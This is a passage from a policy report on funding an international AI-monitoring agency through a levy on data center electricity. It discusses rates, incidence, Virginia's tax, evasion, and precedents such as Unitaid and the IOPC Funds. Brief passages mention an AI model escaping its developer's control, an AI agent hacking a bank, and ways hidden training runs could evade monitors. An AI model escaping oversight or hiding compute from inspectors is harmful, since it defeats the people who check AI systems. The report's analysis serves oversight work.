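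The medium agency needs a rate much lower than Virginia's. Even if it relied on AI-focused data centers and a third of their electricity escaped the levy, $2.20 per megawatt-hour would pay for it. That would add 0.3 cents to the price of an H100-hour, or 0.11 percent of the transaction price. With a responsiveness of 1, the waste would be about $120,000 a year on a budget of $220 million. The large agency would need $20 per megawatt-hour, which would add 1 percent to the price and waste about $10 million. If a treaty stopped all training and the rate had to rise to $40, the levy would add 2 percent and waste about $20 million.

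The levy is larger relative to a power bill. If a data center pays 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, Virginia's rate adds 14 percent to its bill, which gives the operator a reason to buy more efficient chips and cooling. If each 1 percent rise in the price of power cut electricity use by 0.2 percent, the waste would be about 1.4 cents per dollar raised. Using less electricity would also reduce pollution and strain on the grid, which would offset part of that waste.

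Albrecht would rather use a broad consumption tax, which must raise the same amount and also distorts some choices. For the medium agency, the efficiency gained by switching would be worth less than one inspector's salary. A better practical argument for using an existing tax is that a new one needs its own rules, forms and auditors, which could easily cost more than the distortion.

### Korinek's "little bit of money"

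Albrecht quotes Korinek as saying that a compute tax would raise only "a little bit of money" and would not make a significant impact. Korinek's work with Lockwood is about how to fund government as AI erodes taxes on labor, and Albrecht uses the remark to argue that compute cannot fund a basic income. Both are right that a compute tax could not meet needs that large. Paying each of roughly 260 million American adults $1,000 a year would cost $260 billion, almost 1,200 times the medium agency's budget.

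Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, reach a similar view by looking at the federal debt, which the Congressional Budget Office expects to grow from 101 percent of the economy to 175 percent by 2056. They doubt that any of the proposed AI taxes could change that path much, and they favor doing more to tax capital income in general.

If all the world's data centers paid Virginia's rate, the levy would raise only around a thousandth of US federal revenue, but that is 24 times the cost of the medium agency. Monitoring needs only a little bit of money, so Korinek's remark is a better argument for the levy than against it.

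### The case for slowing AI down

Some economists want a compute tax because it would discourage AI. Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), called it a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation" in remarks that Albrecht quotes. Economists at Dartmouth and MIT had earlier found that firms automate too quickly because they ignore the consequences for their workers. According to Dartmouth's *Study* (2022), these economists would halve the speed of automation. One of them, Nathan Zorzi, proposed a tax to slow it while workers retrain.

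Korinek and Lockwood also describe an exception to their advice against taxing compute. When redistributing income is costly, a government may do better to tax technologies that replace workers, so that companies develop more technologies that help workers. The idea comes from earlier work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, and Korinek and Lockwood say that similar reasoning applies to taxes on compute or tokens. This reasoning no longer holds once human labor has lost most of its value. Albrecht and the Reason Foundation both repeat Korinek and Lockwood's comparison with taxing steel but leave out the exception.

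Critics say a compute tax is too blunt. According to PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026), Yale economist Pascual Restrepo objected that it would slow useful applications such as drug discovery along with all other uses of AI, and that heavy taxes could push AI development overseas. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford pointed out that companies already pay less tax in total when they replace workers with machines, and suggested fixing that imbalance first.

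A monitoring levy is too small to matter much in this dispute. If a company can pay a worker $60,000 for a job or use AI that costs $10,000, a levy of 0.56 percent adds $56 to the cost of the AI. The tax would have to exceed 500 percent to make the worker cheaper. Supporters of the levy therefore can't use Johnson's argument, and the damage Restrepo fears from heavy taxation is not a good argument against the levy.

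### Whether the levy would charge for AI's risks

Pigou's argument for corrective taxes could also apply to AI developers. If a model helps someone attack a power grid, or escapes its developer's control, most of the victims will be people who had no say in building it. Korinek and Lockwood do not address this argument in their case against taxing compute. They say in a footnote that they do not analyze taxes that correct for AI's harms, among which they include existential risks.

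Nobody knows how much harm to expect from each additional unit of AI activity, so governments can't calculate the corrective rate. At Virginia's rate, the levy on a training run of 10^27 FLOP on H100s would be about $11 million. That roughly matches the expected harm if the run has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, which works out to $10 million. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is $1 billion, and the levy would need to be about a hundred times higher.

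Even at the right average rate, a uniform levy would not account for most of what makes a project risky. It would charge a weather model and a cyberattack model the same if they used the same amount of electricity, and it would charge a developer with strong safeguards as much as one with none. Faivre and Cen warn that corrective taxes work poorly when a government cannot adjust them for the factors that determine harm.

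Zvi, in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, makes a related objection to taxing each request to a model. Most requests are useful and carry little risk, while the greatest danger comes from training ever larger models. Zvi would instead tax training runs, with the tax rising faster than the size of the run, so that the tax on a run ten times as large might be a hundred times as high. Zvi wrote this when GPT-4 was current and people mostly supervised the models they used. Using a model is riskier now that agents work for hours on their own, but a tax on all electricity would still apply the same rate to risky and harmless agents.

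An electricity levy is better aimed at the harm that data centers do to their neighbors. Ramzanali writes that tax policy can make data centers bear such costs. Faivre and Cen report that the utility AEP told households in Ohio to expect a $27 rise in their electricity bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centers. But these costs vary between grids, and the money from an international levy would go to inspectors instead of the households.

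Albrecht responds to the case for a corrective tax by arguing that computing may also benefit people who don't pay for it. Manufacturers learn from each chip they make, which lowers the price for later buyers, although Albrecht concedes that Nvidia may keep most of this gain. AI, like steam power and electricity, also lets other businesses invent products that its developers never foresaw. If such benefits outweigh the harms, the right policy is a subsidy rather than a tax. Albrecht doesn't ask for a subsidy, and distrusts claims about both positive and negative externalities.

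For a small levy, these side effects matter more than the waste calculated with the earlier formula. Suppose each dollar spent on compute brings other people 20 cents of benefit. With a responsiveness of 1, a levy that raises $220 million also reduces spending on compute by about $220 million, so other people lose $44 million, compared with waste of $120,000. If each dollar instead does 20 cents of expected harm, the levy prevents $44 million of expected harm. Critics of a low rate therefore have a stronger argument in the claim that computing does others more good than harm than in the theorem about intermediate goods, but the evidence for that claim is inconclusive.

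Governments don't have to settle that question to decide on the levy either. Even in the unfavorable case, the levy costs society about a fifth more than the agency's budget, or $264 million instead of $220 million. If governments think inspections are worth the lower amount but not the higher one, they should probably not set up the agency.

### Who would bear the cost

Data center operators would pay the levy first. If many of them compete, the share they pass on to customers depends on how easily each side can adjust:

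customers' share = responsiveness of supply ÷ (responsiveness of supply + responsiveness of demand)

If supply has a responsiveness of 3 and demand a responsiveness of 1, customers pay three-quarters of the levy, or about 1.2 cents of the 1.54 cents on an H100-hour. If operators can hardly add chips, so that supply has a responsiveness of only 0.2, customers pay one-sixth and operators pay the rest.

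The second case is closer to the present, given the shortages of memory chips and grid connections. Sarı's median price for the newest chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, though the mix of chips and sellers also changed. When chips are this scarce, operators already charge as much as customers will pay, so the levy would come mostly out of their profits. As supply catches up, customers would bear more of the cost.

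Chipmakers could bear some of the levy's cost too. If operators expect to earn less from each chip, they will offer less for new ones, and a chipmaker with monopoly profits can accept a lower price and still find production worthwhile.

Economists disagree most about how the tax would affect workers. Albrecht argues that because investors can take their money elsewhere, a tax on capital falls on workers, leaving them with fewer tools and lower wages. According to TaxProf Blog, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in December 2025 that advanced AI and robotics undermine this view, since machines that can operate without workers don't raise workers' wages. The disagreement matters a great deal for a tax that would replace the income tax, but much less for this levy. If roughly 160 million American workers bore its whole cost, each would lose about $1.40 a year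 for the medium agency or $12.50 for the large one.

The small businesses ITIF worries about would also pay little. A company that spends $50,000 a year on AI services would pay about $56 more at the medium agency's rate, even if compute accounted for the whole price of those services and suppliers passed on the full levy.

Any cost that companies pass on to customers weakens the claim that the AI industry would be paying for its own oversight. American data centers serve customers around the world, so businesses in countries that never joined the agreement would then pay part of an American levy through their AI bills.

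## Collecting the levy and dealing with evasion

The revenue estimates so far assume that governments collect most of what companies owe. Virginia is the best place to check that assumption, because it has taxed data centers' electricity since July 1, 2026. The state spends the money within its borders, but a levy to fund inspectors could use much the same rules and paperwork.

### How Virginia's tax works

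The Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), part of the state's two-year budget, sets a rate of $0.011 per kilowatt-hour on all the electricity a data center consumes. It defines a data center as a facility that mainly stores, manages and processes digital data and houses equipment for at least one megawatt of power and cooling, so small server rooms appear to be exempt.

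The definition leaves out facilities that mainly provide internet access or communication services. Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption* (2026) infers from this exclusion that lawmakers were mainly aiming at AI. That seems doubtful, because the definition still covers a site that stores bank records or runs an online shop.

Utilities collect most of the tax. They add it to a data center's bill as a separate line and pass the money to the State Corporation Commission, the state's utility regulator. The commission can therefore deal with a limited number of power suppliers, which already meter their customers. When several companies share a site, whoever is responsible for the utility account owes the tax on the power delivered through it.

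Data centers that generate their own electricity owe the same rate, even if the power comes from wind or sunlight. They pay the commission directly every month and report their use every quarter to the Department of Environmental Quality, which has to verify the figures with the commission. The commission can audit the data centers, but the tax provision does not require an independent meter on the generators.

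A site that draws a constant 500 megawatts would owe about $48 million a year:

500 megawatts × 8,760 hours = 4.38 million megawatt-hours

4.38 million megawatt-hours × $11 = $48.2 million

At an average load of 80 percent, the bill would be $38.5 million.

The state keeps no more than $600 million of the revenue each fiscal year. The rest, minus the commission's costs, goes into a fund that refunds operators in proportion to the tax they paid. If total revenue is $650 million, for example, the fund returns $50 million before those costs, and an operator that paid 1 percent of the tax gets back $500,000. Once revenue passes $600 million, the operators in effect divide a fixed bill according to how much electricity each uses. The table shows what this would mean for the 500-megawatt site, also leaving out the commission's costs.

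| Tax collected statewide | Net bill for the site | Net rate per megawatt-hour |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $500 million | $48.2 million | $11.00 |
| $650 million | $44.5 million | $10.15 |
| $900 million | $32.1 million | $7.33 |
| $1.2 billion | $24.1 million | $5.50 |

The refund gives honest operators a reason to care about cheating. If revenue is above the cap and one company hides a terawatt-hour of electricity use, it avoids $11 million of tax before refunds, and the fund has $11 million less to return to everyone. A levy to pay for inspectors would benefit from the same incentive, because competitors often know more about a company's data centers than tax officials do.

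A monitoring levy would need to last longer than Virginia's tax, which expires on July 1, 2028, because an agency can't offer inspectors a career funded by a two-year tax. Legislators may extend or replace Virginia's tax. They have ordered a study of further ways to raise revenue from the data center industry, with recommendations due by December 15, 2026 (Wingfield, 2026, *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*).

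### The first months of collection

Scott (2026), in *New tax on data center power consumption takes effect slowly*, reports that Virginia's tax brought in only about $26 million for July and August. The commission told state senators in October that the tax should have raised about $100 million for those months.

Taken literally, the receipts imply that Virginia's data centers use about 14 terawatt-hours a year, while the forecast of $600 million implies about 55. The forecast looks more realistic. A summary of JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia*, a study by the legislature's audit commission, puts Northern Virginia alone at 13 percent of the world's reported data center capacity. If it also accounted for 13 percent of the electricity data centers use worldwide, it would have used about 54 terawatt-hours in 2024. Reported capacity is an imperfect guide to electricity use, but the error would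 have to be very large to explain the gap between 54 and 14.

Most of the gap therefore probably comes from late or missing payments. Some of August's electricity may have appeared on September's bills, but a delay of a few weeks would not remove three-quarters of two months' revenue. Utilities also have to work out which of their customers meet the legal definition of a data center, which they had less reason to do before July. Both problems should shrink with time, and *Spanberger's new data center energy consumption tax nets $25 million* (Kutner, 2026) reports that officials were "optimistic" about reaching $600 million a year. To reach that in the first fiscal year, the state would have to average $57 million a month for the remaining ten months, more than four times its monthly average for the first two.

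If governments permanently collected only 26 percent of an international levy on AI-focused data centers, the medium agency would need a rate of about $5.60 per megawatt-hour, up from $2.20 if a third of the base goes untaxed. Companies could easily afford the higher rate, but an agency that planned its first year around the lower one would run out of money by summer. A new levy should therefore begin at least a year before the agency hires most of its staff.

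The public disputes since July have been about how to spend the money. Virginia has used revenue from the tax for health care. *Cornett says he’ll introduce a bill to pass proceeds of the state’s* (Beyer, 2026) describes a Republican plan to give the proceeds to residential electricity customers instead, which Democratic leaders in the state senate think is unlikely to pass. Every country that collected an international levy would face the same pressure to spend the revenue at home.

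Yancey (2026), in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates*, warns that Virginia could gain a financial interest in having more data centers built. The cap limits this problem because the state keeps nothing from additional electricity use after the first $600 million, but every new site still helps the budget until the cap is reached.

There is no clear sign yet that data centers are leaving Virginia because of the tax, but five months is too short to tell. Companies choose sites years in advance, and they may expect the tax to end in 2028. Inside Climate News' *Virginia Senate Proposes to End Data Center Tax Exemption in January* reports that the industry warned earlier in the year that ending the sales tax exemption for data center equipment could halt investment in the state. Legislators kept the exemption and adopted the electricity tax instead.

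The exemption makes Virginia a weak test of whether an electricity tax would make data centers relocate. Data center operators reported $33.2 billion of exempt purchases in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Wingfield. At the state's basic sales tax rate of 5.3 percent, the exemption would be worth almost $1.8 billion, three times the maximum the electricity tax can raise. The Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, cautions against comparing the two too directly, because companies report the exempt purchases themselves and the total changes with construction. Still, an operator that left to escape the electricity tax could give up a larger benefit. A country that charged the levy without offering such an incentive would run a greater risk of driving data centers away.

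### Earlier taxes on computing's electricity

Kazakhstan, Sweden and Norway have longer experience of taxing the electricity used for computing. Cryptocurrency miners, who run computers day and night to earn digital coins, moved to Kazakhstan in large numbers after China banned mining in 2021. In January 2022, Kazakhstan began charging them 1 tenge per kilowatt-hour, a little under a quarter of a US cent. The fee raised roughly 3 billion tenge that year, or about $7 million, which implies that about 3 terawatt-hours of electricity were taxed.

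Many miners in Kazakhstan were never on the tax rolls. Shortly before the fee took effect, officials thought unregistered miners were using about twice as much power as registered ones. The country's share of the world's Bitcoin mining fell in early 2022, but probably not mainly because of the fee. Kazakhstan was short of electricity, the grid operator cut miners off, and police raided illegal sites. Legislators later approved rates of up to 25 tenge from 2023, with the highest rates for miners who bought the cheapest power.

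Kazakhstan's experience is more relevant to the risk of undeclared sites than to the risk of relocation. Cryptocurrency miners can work in warehouses with cheap equipment and slow internet connections, and electricity is their largest running cost. If power makes up 70 percent of a miner's costs, at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, Virginia's rate would raise the miner's costs by 15 percent. The same rate adds roughly half a percent to the price of an AI chip-hour, so a miner has far more reason to hide or leave than an AI company does.

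Sweden is a better example of how ordinary data centers respond to a tax. It cut its electricity tax on large data centers by about 97 percent in 2017 to attract them, then withdrew the discount in July 2023. The rate rose from 0.6 öre per kilowatt-hour to about 39 öre, or roughly 3.7 US cents, more than three times Virginia's rate. Companies kept investing, even though this rate was far above anything the medium agency needs. In June 2024, Microsoft announced it would spend 33.7 billion kronor, about $3.2 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure in Sweden over two years. However, Sweden might have attracted even more investment with the discount, and its electricity is cheap and clean enough to make up for a high tax.

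Norway had also given data centers a reduced rate, and in October 2022 its government proposed ending it. Ministers cited the strain on power supplies and the growth of cryptocurrency mining, and expected the change to raise around 150 million kroner ($14 million) a year. The Nordic governments were withdrawing discounts from an existing tax, so they already had the meters, forms and auditors. A country without an electricity tax would have to create these first, as Virginia did.

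### How companies could escape the levy

An operator can generate power on site and leave some of it off its tax returns. Virginia's law covers such power, but collectors have to rely heavily on what the operator reports. The usual sign of evasion is a utility bill that is too small for the building, its cooling equipment or its declared chips. Gas purchases are also good evidence, because the supplier keeps records of deliveries. If generators turn 45 percent of the energy in gas into electricity, a 500-megawatt site burns gas at a rate of about 1,100 megawatts around the clock. Solar panels need no fuel deliveries, but they take up a lot of visible land. Putting tamper-evident meters on the generators would be simpler than estimating output from fuel or sunlight.

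The penalty for false returns has to be much larger than the tax. A company that evades a tax of *T* with a probability *p* of being caught gains on average unless the total penalty, including the unpaid tax, is more than *T* ÷ *p*. A levy of $3 per megawatt-hour on the 500-megawatt site is about $13 million a year. If auditors catch one cheat in five, the total penalty needs to exceed $66 million for each year of evasion.

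Some companies will argue instead that their buildings aren't data centers. Virginia's definition depends on a facility's "primary" services, which invites arguments over sites that do several things. A company that runs AI models and video calls in one building might call it a communications facility. A car manufacturer might treat its computing hall as part of the factory. Signs of an undeclared data center include a load that barely changes between day and night, unusually high power use for the floor area, and deliveries of AI chips to an address with no data center tax account. Lawmakers could avoid many of these arguments by taxing the electricity that goes to computing equipment and its cooling, whatever else happens in the building.

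Thresholds cause a similar problem. A one-megawatt threshold would exempt sites with up to about 700 H100s, more than 40 times the 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft agreement. Many groups of chips that inspectors would want to see might therefore never appear in the tax records. Exempting these sites would lose little revenue, since a one-megawatt site would pay only about $26,000 a year at $3 per megawatt-hour. The threshold should still apply to the combined total of all sites under common ownership, so that a company can't avoid the levy by dividing a large facility into small ones. Small sites with AI chips could also register without paying.

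### Moving the work abroad

A company can avoid the levy legally by building its next data center in a country that doesn't charge it, but this would rarely be worthwhile. A 500-megawatt site would earn almost $1 billion a month at the revenue per megawatt that Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate. If building abroad delayed the opening by two months, the company would lose nearly $2 billion of revenue to save $48 million a year, even at Virginia's rate. Some of that revenue would have gone on operating costs, but the delay would still cost many years' worth of tax. Grid connections, fiber and customers matter more than the levy to the choice of site. JLARC lists all three among the reasons for Northern Virginia's growth, along with land and the tax incentive.

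Companies can move computing jobs more easily than buildings. A company with data centers in several countries can send a training run to the cheapest one within hours, but only if it has idle chips there, and most chips are busy while they are scarce. If supply catches up, a small difference in tax could cause more work to move. If jobs moved to avoid the tax, tax officials would see taxed electricity fall in participating countries while the same companies' chip purchases or power use rose elsewhere. A drop in electricity use alone would not prove that companies had moved work, because a slump or more efficient chips could also cause it.

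Members could respond by charging companies for computing they buy in countries outside the agreement. A customer would pay the same amount per chip-hour whether the data center was at home or abroad, minus any similar levy already paid. The customer's invoices would show the chip-hours but might not show where the machines really are. Governments could also tax data centers abroad, as President Trump has threatened to do. At $3 per megawatt-hour, the revenue at stake is probably too small to justify either measure until there is evidence of substantial leakage.

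### Undeclared sites and government computing

Some owners may declare nothing. If an undeclared site uses the grid, the utility knows about it, so collectors can ask for a list of every customer above a certain load and compare it with the tax accounts. The Virginia General Assembly's *Budget Bill* (2026) would help with such checks because it orders the commission to gather data centers' electricity contracts, water use and generator permits every year. Collectors should visit any site that pays no tax but uses a great deal of water for cooling or has permits for large generators.

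Off-grid sites are harder to find, but heat visible from the air, new gas pipelines or chips missing from the register could reveal them. Their owners may have gone off-grid for reasons other than avoiding the levy. A company or government that wanted to hide a prohibited training run would gain little by saving a few million dollars in tax, and it might pay in full so that the site looked like an ordinary data center. Good tax compliance is therefore weak evidence that a country is obeying an AI agreement.

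Government and military data centers may not have to pay. Virginia's tax provision contains no general exemption for public bodies, but American states cannot tax the federal government directly. Other countries would probably exempt their armed forces and intelligence services. The exemption could also spread to commercial work if private contractors ran it at a site the government officially owned. One sign of this would be an operator that claims government status for a data center while selling its computing time to outside customers.

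Exempting military sites from the tax would lose little revenue. A site with a constant load of 100 megawatts would owe about $2.6 million a year at $3 per megawatt-hour. But if the exemption also excuses the site from reporting, inspectors would be unable to monitor the computing that other governments are likely to fear most. The law should therefore treat payment and reporting as separate duties. A government could report its exempt electricity as a national total and pay an equivalent amount from its treasury, without naming the sites. Other members would have to decide in the treaty, rather than in the tax rules, whether they could accept that total without checking it.

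### Tax records as evidence

John McAuliff, a Virginia state delegate whose district includes part of the county with the most data centers, sees the tax as a source of information. He says in NOTUS's *‘The Battle Line Has Been Drawn’ Around Virginia’s Data Centers* that the state will learn how much electricity the industry uses, because it collects the tax on every kilowatt-hour and caps only how much of the revenue it keeps. The low early receipts show the limits of this argument, since tax records omit any electricity use that collectors fail to detect.

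Complete records would help monitors estimate how much computing takes place and where. Suppose a company declares 100,000 AI chips at a site, each drawing 2 kilowatts with its share of cooling, for a total of about 200 megawatts. If the company pays tax on 500 megawatts, inspectors can ask what uses the other 300. It may be ordinary servers or undeclared AI chips, and inspectors would have to visit the site to find out. Low consumption is more conclusive, because a site that has used only 20 megawatts all year can't have kept 100,000 such chips busy.

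Monthly electricity totals show very little about what the chips are doing. A training run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft, would take about 970 megawatt-hours on H100s. A 500-megawatt site uses that much in two hours, and about 365,000 megawatt-hours in a month. A prohibited run could therefore go unnoticed because it would change the monthly total by less than 1 percent. Readings every few seconds might help distinguish training from inference, but tax collectors don't need them, and companies would object to giving competitors' governments such a detailed picture of their work.

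The electricity account may also not be in the AI developer's name. In a rented data center, the landlord often pays the utility, while the AI developer pays rent and a cloud company owns the chips. Monitors would need a tax return that lists the site's address, the chips' owner and the main tenants, as well as the electricity used.

Tax secrecy is the larger obstacle. Under the budget bill, the commission gives legislators only aggregated data on electricity, water and generators. The state's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) must leave out any information that could identify a business. These rules protect trade secrets, and most countries have something similar. Inspectors would see only a state or national total, from which they could tell that too few chips had been declared but not where to find the rest. In a small country with one or two operators,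 even the total could identify a business and might have to stay secret.

Legislators could solve this in the law that creates the levy. Companies would file one return for the tax office and a shorter one for the monitors, giving each site's location, capacity and electricity use but not its revenue or customers. The monitors would have to keep this information confidential, including from other governments' tax offices. Linking the levy to monitoring would give some companies another reason to hide their chips. But the levy is small, and a company that refuses to tell inspectors where its chips are would be a problem under any agreement.

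### Collecting from chipmakers

Governments could avoid many of these difficulties by collecting the levy from the companies that make or sell AI chips. Fewer than 20 factories produce the most advanced ones, so auditors could compare a small number of tax returns with factory output. Governments would still collect the levy if a buyer used its own generators, called its data centre a factory or put it in a country outside the agreement. Armed forces would also pay, through the price of the chips, unless the law gave them a refund.

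The charge could be modest. A current chip that draws 2 kilowatts around the clock uses about 70 megawatt-hours in four years, so an electricity levy of $3 per megawatt-hour would cost its owner $210. If companies have 8.6 million such chips and replace a quarter each year, a charge of about $100 per new chip would pay for the medium agency. Paying for the large one would take about $930 per new chip, or 3 percent of the price of an H100.

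Chipmakers' tax records would also be more useful to monitors than electricity bills, because they could show the model, serial number and first buyer of every chip. That is most of the information needed to start a chip register. Monitors could still lose track of chips after the first sale, because many pass through server manufacturers and distributors before reaching a data center, and smugglers can resell them. The charge would have to be a fixed sum per chip to cover companies such as Google that design chips for their own use. It would still miss chips made outside the agreement, which makes China's participation essential now that Huawei produces AI chips.

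The main weakness of any tax on chip sales is that revenue depends on new purchases. A tax on electricity is a safer source of money, and governments could use chipmakers' records to check who should be paying it. They could require those records without taxing the chips, or add a small registration fee to cover the cost of keeping them.

Collecting at the source would also concentrate the money in a few places. If the factories paid, Taiwan would collect a large share of the levy, because its factories make most of the advanced chips. If the companies that design the chips paid, the United States would collect most of it. Either government would then hold money meant for inspectors who answer to all the members.

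## Getting the money to an international body

National tax offices would hold most of the revenue from an AI levy, and a monitoring agency could spend none of it until the law required someone to hand it over. Companies could pay the agency directly under a treaty. Governments could collect a common tax and pass it on, or pay dues based on how much AI compute they host. The agency could also charge companies for audits. These routes differ mainly in what legislatures must approve and who can cut off the money.

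| Route | What the law has to do | Who can stop the money | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies pay the agency | A treaty defines who owes what, and each member makes the debt enforceable in its courts | Governments that don't enforce it | Oil companies' payments for tanker spills |
| Governments pass on a common tax | Each legislature adopts the tax and commits the revenue | Any legislature or treasury | Airline ticket levy for global health |
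| Governments pay dues scaled to compute | A treaty sets the formula, and each government budgets for its share | Any government | Shipping dues based on tonnage |
| The agency charges for audits | National laws require companies to buy the audits | Governments that repeal the requirement | Fees for patent and satellite filings |

### Ordinary dues and donations

Governments usually pay for international bodies through membership dues, and this works badly. Franczak and Abrar (2026) report in *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process*, a paper for the United Nations University, that UN members owed about $1.57 billion in dues at the end of 2025. That equals 46 percent of the UN's 2026 budget. In January 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres warned of "imminent financial collapse."

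One of the UN's budget rules makes the shortage worse. Suppose members owe $100 million but pay only $80 million, so the UN cuts its spending to $80 million. This rule treats the other $20 million as unspent and requires the UN to credit it to members, although the UN never received it. A treaty that copied this rule would make it very hard for a monitoring agency to save for a year when revenue falls.

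Donations are even less reliable. Curl notes that the International Organization for Migration got 95 percent of its 2024 budget from voluntary contributions. Some observers thought the World Health Organization was slow to declare the coronavirus an emergency because it feared losing China's donations. An AI agency would face this pressure constantly, since almost any finding about an American or Chinese developer would upset one of the two governments.

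Curl proposes five principles for funding an AI organization:

1. Compulsory dues should follow a formula that aligns members' interests with the organization's.
2. Members that can't pay should get some flexibility, but the organization should be able to penalize members that don't pay.
3. The organization should be able to do its core work even if every donor withdrew.
4. It should have formal rules for donations that come with conditions.
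5. It should cover part of its costs by charging for services.

An international body can be flexible about dues, as the European physics laboratory CERN was with Greece. During its debt crisis in 2011, Greece had to choose between paying its CERN dues and funding its own research institutes. CERN temporarily suspended the dues and kept Greece as a member. Curl also mentions two penalties for unpaid dues. The UN suspended Lebanon's voting rights in 2023, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) withholds technical help from members in arrears.

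Stopping inspections would be a poor way for a monitoring agency to penalize a government that doesn't pay, because the government would gain some secrecy. The agency would have to keep inspecting and use another penalty, such as suspending the government's vote or its right to buy AI chips from other members.

Curl recommends that conditional donations follow rules drafted by the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas. Each project would need a minimum number of donors, no donor could supply more than a set share of a program's budget, and the organization would decide in advance which conditions it accepts. Under cknoll's plan, Anthropic would put up $1 billion, which would exceed almost any cap on a single donor's share unless other companies gave similar amounts.

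Curl's scheme has three sources of money: dues, donations and the organization's own earnings. It doesn't include a tax on AI companies.

### Companies paying directly under a treaty

Oil companies have paid an international body directly for decades. After the tanker *Torrey Canyon* spilled its cargo off England in 1967, governments agreed on what became the International Oil Pollution Compensation (IOPC) Funds, which compensate victims of tanker spills. Anyone in a member country who receives more than 150,000 tons a year of the types of oil they cover has to contribute.

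Members report how much oil each company received, and the organization divides its costs among the companies by tonnage. If costs were $50 million and the companies received 1 billion tons of oil in a year, the charge would be 5 cents a ton, and a refinery that received 10 million tons would pay $500,000. Franczak and Abrar give only a rough figure for the scheme's scale, hundreds of millions of dollars.

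An AI treaty could do the same with electricity. Suppose the agency's budget is $500 million and companies use 150 million megawatt-hours at AI-focused data centers. A company that runs one 500-megawatt site at a constant load uses 4.38 million megawatt-hours, or 2.9 percent of the total, so the agency would bill it $14.6 million.

The treaty alone would not let the agency collect that bill. A treaty normally binds governments rather than companies, so each member would need a law that makes its companies liable and sets penalties for those that don't pay. In the United States, the Senate's two-thirds vote for the treaty would probably not be enough, because revenue bills must start in the House of Representatives. Both chambers would also have to pass a tax law. Congress could instead approve the whole agreement through ordinary legislation, as it did in 1945 when the United States joined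 the International Monetary Fund.

Letting the agency raise the rate later would be harder, because many constitutions reserve taxation to the legislature. A treaty could reduce this problem by fixing the formula and a maximum rate in advance, so that the agency only has to calculate the rate.

Oil companies accepted the charge partly because the rules cap shipowners' liability, standardize claims and spread the cost of a rare disaster across the industry. Måns Jacobsson, who ran the IOPC Funds for two decades, called the original fund a mutual insurance company "set up by governments but financed by oil interests." Franczak and Abrar conclude that industry levies become politically possible when they look like insurance rather than punishment.

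It isn't obvious what an AI treaty should offer in return. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed in November 2026 that an AI lab should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). A fund like the IOPC's could compensate the bank, but a cap on liability would weaken a developer's reason to prevent the attack, and the worst AI accidents could cost far more than any fund holds. Compensation would also leave less money for inspections. A safer offer would be a single set of inspections that every member accepts, so that companies don't need a separate one in each country.

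Members could also make companies pay by controlling access to customers. French President Emmanuel Macron argued at the same event, a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, that agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security should be a condition for access to markets. If members made payment a condition too, a country with no data centers could help enforce the charge by refusing to let non-payers sell there. This would work best if large markets took part, because a company could easily give up sales in a small market like Barbados.

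Neither the United States nor mainland China belongs to the IOPC scheme. The United States pays for its own oil spill fund with a tax on each barrel. An oil treaty can work without these two countries because others import plenty of oil, but an AI treaty without them would leave out most of the computing it was meant to monitor and most of the companies that should pay.

### National taxes passed on to an agency

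The best precedent for a common tax is the airline ticket levy that funds Unitaid, a global health agency. France and Brazil championed the levy, which began in 2006. Each participating country adds a small charge to tickets sold in its territory, with a higher rate for business and first class. Airlines collect the levy with the fare and pay it to national authorities, much as Virginia's utilities collect the tax on data centers.

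In France, the aviation authority collects the tax and sends the revenue to a separate solidarity fund instead of the general budget. The French tax raised around €370 million in 2023, of which €210 million went to Unitaid. At the exchange rate used in the cost estimates, €210 million is about $240 million, enough to pay for the medium agency. The French government reports that the tax has had no effect on air traffic or tourism.

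Other countries have added much less. By 2024, France and nine other countries had the levy: Cameroon, Chile, Congo, Guinea, Madagascar, Mali, Mauritius, Niger and South Korea. Norway contributes part of its carbon dioxide tax instead. Franczak and Abrar estimate that the levy raises about $300 million a year and could raise $1 billion to $3 billion if the whole G20 adopted it.

The long-run average is lower. According to the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), the ticket levy had raised over $2.5 billion since 2006, or about $130 million a year. Unitaid also depends on one industry, and ticket sales collapsed during the pandemic. Data center use is unlikely to fall as quickly as air travel did, but an AI levy would rely on the United States at least as heavily as Unitaid relies on France.

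Attempts to copy the ticket levy have mostly failed. Franczak and Abrar mention a proposed small charge on mining and other extraction and a levy to help countries damaged by climate change. They think new levies need a coalition of rich and poor countries, with a rich country going first.

A common AI tax would need less international law than direct payments by companies. Governments would have to agree on what to tax, a minimum rate, and how much to pass on. Each country would then adopt the tax through its own legislature and could collect it through its existing tax office. A political promise to pass the money on would not be legally binding. A treaty could make passing it on a legal duty, but national laws would still have to release the money. In the United States, money can leave the Treasury only under an appropriation made by law. Congress could pass a standing appropriation that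 doesn't need yearly renewal, but a later Congress could repeal it.

### The Adaptation Fund's share of carbon credits

The Adaptation Fund, which helps poorer countries cope with climate change, got its income by selling emissions credits. Under the Kyoto Protocol, projects that reduced emissions in developing countries earned these credits and could sell them to buyers in rich countries. The fund received 2 percent of the credits.

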